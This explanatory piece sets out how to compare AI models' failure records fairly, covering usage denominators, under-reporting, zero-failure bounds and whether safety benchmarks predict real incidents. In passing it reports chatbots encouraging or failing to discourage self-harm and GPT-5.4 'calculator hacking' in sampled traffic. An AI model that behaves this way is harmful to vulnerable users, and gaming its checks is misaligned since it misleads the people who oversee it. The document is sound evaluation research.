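To compare two models' records, we need rough figures for how much people used each model and what share of its failures was recorded. Developers rarely publish usage figures, and nobody can directly observe the share of failures recorded. A comparison can still be sound if the gap between the models is larger than any plausible difference in reporting.

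### A worked example

The steps from occurrence to record reduce to three factors:

recorded failures = uses × failures per use × share of failures recorded

Suppose Model A has 30 recorded failures in 300 million conversations, and Model B has 6 in 20 million. Suppose also that 10% of A's failures and 40% of B's are recorded, perhaps because B's developer publishes more.

| | Model A | Model B |
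|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 30 | 6 |
| Conversations | 300 million | 20 million |
| Recorded failures per million | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of failures recorded | 10% | 40% |
| Actual failures | 300 | 15 |
| Actual failures per million | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Model A looks worse than model B by the raw count of failures, but B looks worse when we divide each count by the model's use. If we also allow for under-reporting, A looks worse again.

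We can compare the models without knowing exactly what share of each one's failures gets recorded. B's recorded rate is three times A's, so B's actual rate is higher as long as its failures are less than three times as likely as A's to be recorded. We can rank B as worse if we have good reason to think the shares differ by a factor of two at most, but we shouldn't rank them if we can't rule out a factor of four.

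Chance also makes the comparison uncertain. Fifteen failures in 20 million conversations are consistent with an underlying rate of 0.42 to 1.24 per million, at 95% confidence. That range includes A's rate, so even complete reporting wouldn't settle which model fails more often.

### How uneven is reporting?

California requires companies testing driverless cars to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. This gives researchers a rare chance to check the AI Incident Database against mandatory reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the two sources from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports in a month.

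If the database had caught a steady share of the collisions, the two series should have risen and fallen together. Their correlation was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised it to no more than 0.20. Small monthly counts would weaken the correlation even with steady reporting, but the result is still a reason not to multiply a database count by a fixed correction factor.

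The recorded share of chatbot failures can be tiny. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in US conversations where people sought support for either.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |
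| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The number of entries rose sixfold while the estimated failure rate fell by almost half. Half of the 2025 entries were safety tests or general accounts covering many people, so the database contained very few individual cases.

The estimates are rough. The team applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. It also took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's results on especially challenging conversations, which probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary ones. Allowing for this uncertainty, the team gave only a 59% probability to its conclusion that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

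Reporting habits also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI adds incidents to the database, but that each incident gets less coverage as the technology becomes routine. A model released when chatbots were new may therefore have a fuller record than one released later. Developers' own figures, such as the number of accounts they ban, also rise when developers spend more on detection.

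### What is public about use?

Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* points out that almost no other use of AI has a public measure like the mileage of driverless cars.

Developers mostly publish totals for whole products. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). When Anthropic went public in November, it reported about 40 million customers without separating individuals from businesses. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* gives a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app, and says that monthly and weekly figures aren't directly comparable. Someone who opens an app once a month is counted in its monthly total but in only one of about four weekly totals.

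None of these figures separates the models within a product. They also count someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who runs a coding agent all day and so gives the model far more chances to fail.

| Public source | What it measures | Main weakness as a denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' user totals | People using a product | No split by model, and no measure of how much each person uses it |
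| Web traffic estimates | Visits to a chatbot's website | Leave out use through other companies' software |
| Surveys | Share of people using a product for a purpose, such as health advice | People know the product's name but seldom the model's |
| Routing services | Text processed by each model | Cover only the service's own customers |
| Downloads of open weights | Copies that people or programs fetched | Don't show how much anyone used a copy |

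Routing services come closest to providing the usage data a compiler needs, because they can count traffic by model. OpenRouter publishes totals for each model in tokens. But most people use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so a model's share of OpenRouter's traffic may be very different from its share elsewhere. Token counts also exaggerate the use of models that reason at length before answering. OpenRouter's totals would be a good denominator for failures its own customers reported, since both figures would cover the same people.

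The right denominator also depends on the question. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures and shouldn't be a correction added afterwards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports test conversations about suicide attempts by US teenagers in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the estimated monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because the team put the share of use at 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol's platform and 3% for Claude. A parent choosing a chatbot needs to know the rate of inadequate answers, but a regulator also has to decide where to act first, and that requires the burden.

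A company's high incident total may reflect heavy use rather than frequent failure. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample of US securities filers except Alphabet, Google's parent.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own equipment. The developer has no logs of those conversations and can't count them or recall the copies.

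Abraham and colleagues faced this problem when they studied deepfakes. With no equivalent of mileage, they estimated exposure from the stars users gave eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub, and gave older stars less weight. Stars measure interest in a tool, which may have little to do with how often people use it. Abraham and colleagues also point out that Uber could suspend all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018, while no company controlled the deepfake tools, which people had copied thousands of times.

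Download counts for a language model are similarly hard to interpret. One download might serve a company's million customers, and another might come from an automated test that deletes the copy minutes later. People also share compressed or modified versions under new names. Because we don't know how much an open-weight model is used or what share of its failures is recorded, we can learn very little from a short failure record.

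Fixes to an open-weight model reach only the people who install them, so failures of an old version may continue for years. But open weights make individual reports easier to check, because researchers can keep the exact version and rerun it long after the developer has replaced it.

A practical compromise is to study an open-weight model as one hosting company runs it. The host can count requests and may keep logs, but the result applies only to that host's configuration.

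### Unequal windows and different users

Two models observed for the same length of time can have had very different amounts of use. A timeline in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) shows ChatGPT growing from just over 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to 1.2 billion by the autumn. A model that became ChatGPT's default in October would have had about a third more potential users than one that became the default in February.

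Many models are heavily used for only a short time. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.1's traffic from 12 November to 9 December 2025 and GPT-5.2's from 11 December. A six-month window for GPT-5.1 would probably contain about four weeks of heavy use, followed by months in which most people had moved to its successor. Dividing the number of failures by the number of days would therefore make GPT-5.1 look safer than it was, but dividing by the number of conversations would correct for the drop in use.

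Newer models have had less time for their failures to be reported. In the driverless-car data, the average delay between an event and its report was 170 days. The fairest comparison gives both models the same time for reports to arrive. If one model came out 18 months ago and the other eight months ago, a compiler could count only failures that occurred in each model's first two months and were reported within the following six. This discards some data on the older model but keeps its longer history from counting against it.

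Models can also attract users with different tasks. Suppose two models each fail once per million coding requests and ten times per million health questions. If coding makes up 90% of Model C's use and 50% of Model D's, and health questions make up the rest, C fails 1.9 times per million requests overall and D fails 5.5 times. D's overall rate is nearly three times as high, although the models are equally reliable at both tasks. Researchers can correct for this by calculating each model's failure rate for each task and weighting the rates by the same mix of tasks, but they need to know what people used each model for.

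A fix partway through the window also makes the average failure rate misleading. Suppose a model has 50 failures in 10 million conversations during its first month. The developer then fixes a fault, and the model has 10 failures in the next 50 million conversations. The rate is 5 per million before the fix and 0.2 per million after it, but 1 per million overall, which describes neither period. A back-test of the scores at release should use the rate before the fix, and someone choosing a model today should use the rate after it.

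### Why no recorded failures isn't a zero rate

Suppose someone checks 10,000 uses of a model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the uses are independent, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)^10,000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0003, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the number of uses checked gives roughly the same limit.

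A rate of 0.03% is 300 failures per million, or 300 times Model A's actual rate in the worked example. To show that a model fails less than once per million uses, someone would have to check about three million uses and find no failures.

The calculation assumes that the checkers catch every failure. If they catch only one in ten, the upper limit rises to about 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that the uses are independent and typical of what the model does in practice. Ten thousand messages from 100 people provide less information than the same number from 10,000 people, because one person's messages tend to resemble each other.

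Williams and colleagues used a more cautious limit when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 items of GPT-5.4 traffic. The shortcut would have given a limit of about 0.0004%. They assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind in their audit only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raised the limit to 0.0029%, nearly seven times as high.

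Testers who keep checking and stop as soon as the limit looks low enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues developed a limit on the chance of an unseen failure mode, and this limit stays valid no matter when testing stops. The basic method requires independent samples from real use and a reliable way to identify failures.

Public failure records meet none of these conditions, so "none found" in a public database doesn't give us an upper limit at all.

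### Do benchmark scores predict later failures?

No published study appears to have correlated models' benchmark scores with their later incident counts in public databases. The best available evidence is the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, which covered only four models from one developer.

OpenAI's benchmark barely beat chance at predicting the direction of large changes, partly because it reported no extremism failures for any of the four models. Three of its six misses in 13 cases were ties in that category. In real use, the extremism failure rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 responses to 2.0, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. The benchmark was right in 7 of the 10 cases where it predicted any change. That is better than its overall result, but 10 cases is a very small sample.

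A perfect score could also be misleading. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the benchmark for non-violent wrongdoing, and a forecast based on its scores predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 11.4.

To relate benchmark scores to real use, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying the share of benchmark prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. The paper applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, using request frequencies from the public WildChat conversations.

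| Category | Benchmark prompts not refused | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The final column follows the paper's formula. The paper's printed values for violence and sexual content don't match that formula, and they put the two categories in the opposite order. The model does worst on violence in the benchmark, but after weighting, sexual content produces about six times as many expected failures as violence.

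These figures are forecasts, since nobody compared them with Claude 3 Haiku's real failures. They depend on benchmark prompts being about as hard to refuse as real requests in the same category. The WildChat frequencies date from 2023 and 2024, and people who accepted free access in return for sharing their conversations may not be typical users.

Comparing only a few models can also produce correlations that disappear in a larger sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two safety benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks itself. Among seven models, those better at recognizing harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

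The first result could easily have been chance. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation across all 18 models was also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. A back-test with seven models could just as easily make a useless benchmark look predictive.

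After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation (+0.72 across 19 models) between scores on AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. Some agreement is expected because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Neither measures harm in real use.

The choice of benchmark also matters. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those assigned to the same concept ranked models fairly consistently for capabilities but not for safety. A failed back-test of one safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the others.

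Developers have better evidence than they publish. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they based their own safety evaluations on red-teaming, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks.

### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | What it improves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
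| Compare models from the same developer | Disclosure habits and users are more alike | Comparisons between competing products |
| Match the observation windows | Models get equal time to fail and for reports to arrive | Later failures and much of an older model's record |
| Compare one type of failure at a time | Failures are about equally easy to notice | Larger counts and an overall verdict |
| Report bounds instead of single estimates | Doubts about use and reporting stay visible | A ranking, if the bounds overlap |
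| Check random samples of real use | Failures count even if no user reported them | Some privacy, and most rare failures |

The first three work well together. For example, a researcher could compare fabricated facts in two successive ChatGPT models during each model's second and third weeks after release. Williams and colleagues set a similar window for GPT-5.4, from day 7 to day 21. But reporting can change even within one company, as it did at OpenAI between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5.

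Comparing models from different developers usually requires bounds on the share of failures that reach the record. Suppose the recorded failure rate is 0.1 per million for Model A and 0.3 per million for Model B, and that between 5% and 20% of A's failures are recorded, compared with between 20% and 60% of B's. A's actual rate is then between 0.5 and 2 per million, and B's is between 0.5 and 1.5. B's range lies within A's, so the researcher should leave the two models unranked.

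Random samples are the best way to compare two models on common failures. At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, a random sample of 100,000 responses should contain about 35 cases, whether or not any user noticed them. Donated conversations are an imperfect substitute because people who donate may differ from those who don't.

Sampling works much less well for rare failures. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1.0 per million from 0.75, researchers would need to check about 220 million conversations with each model, and Model B has had only 20 million.
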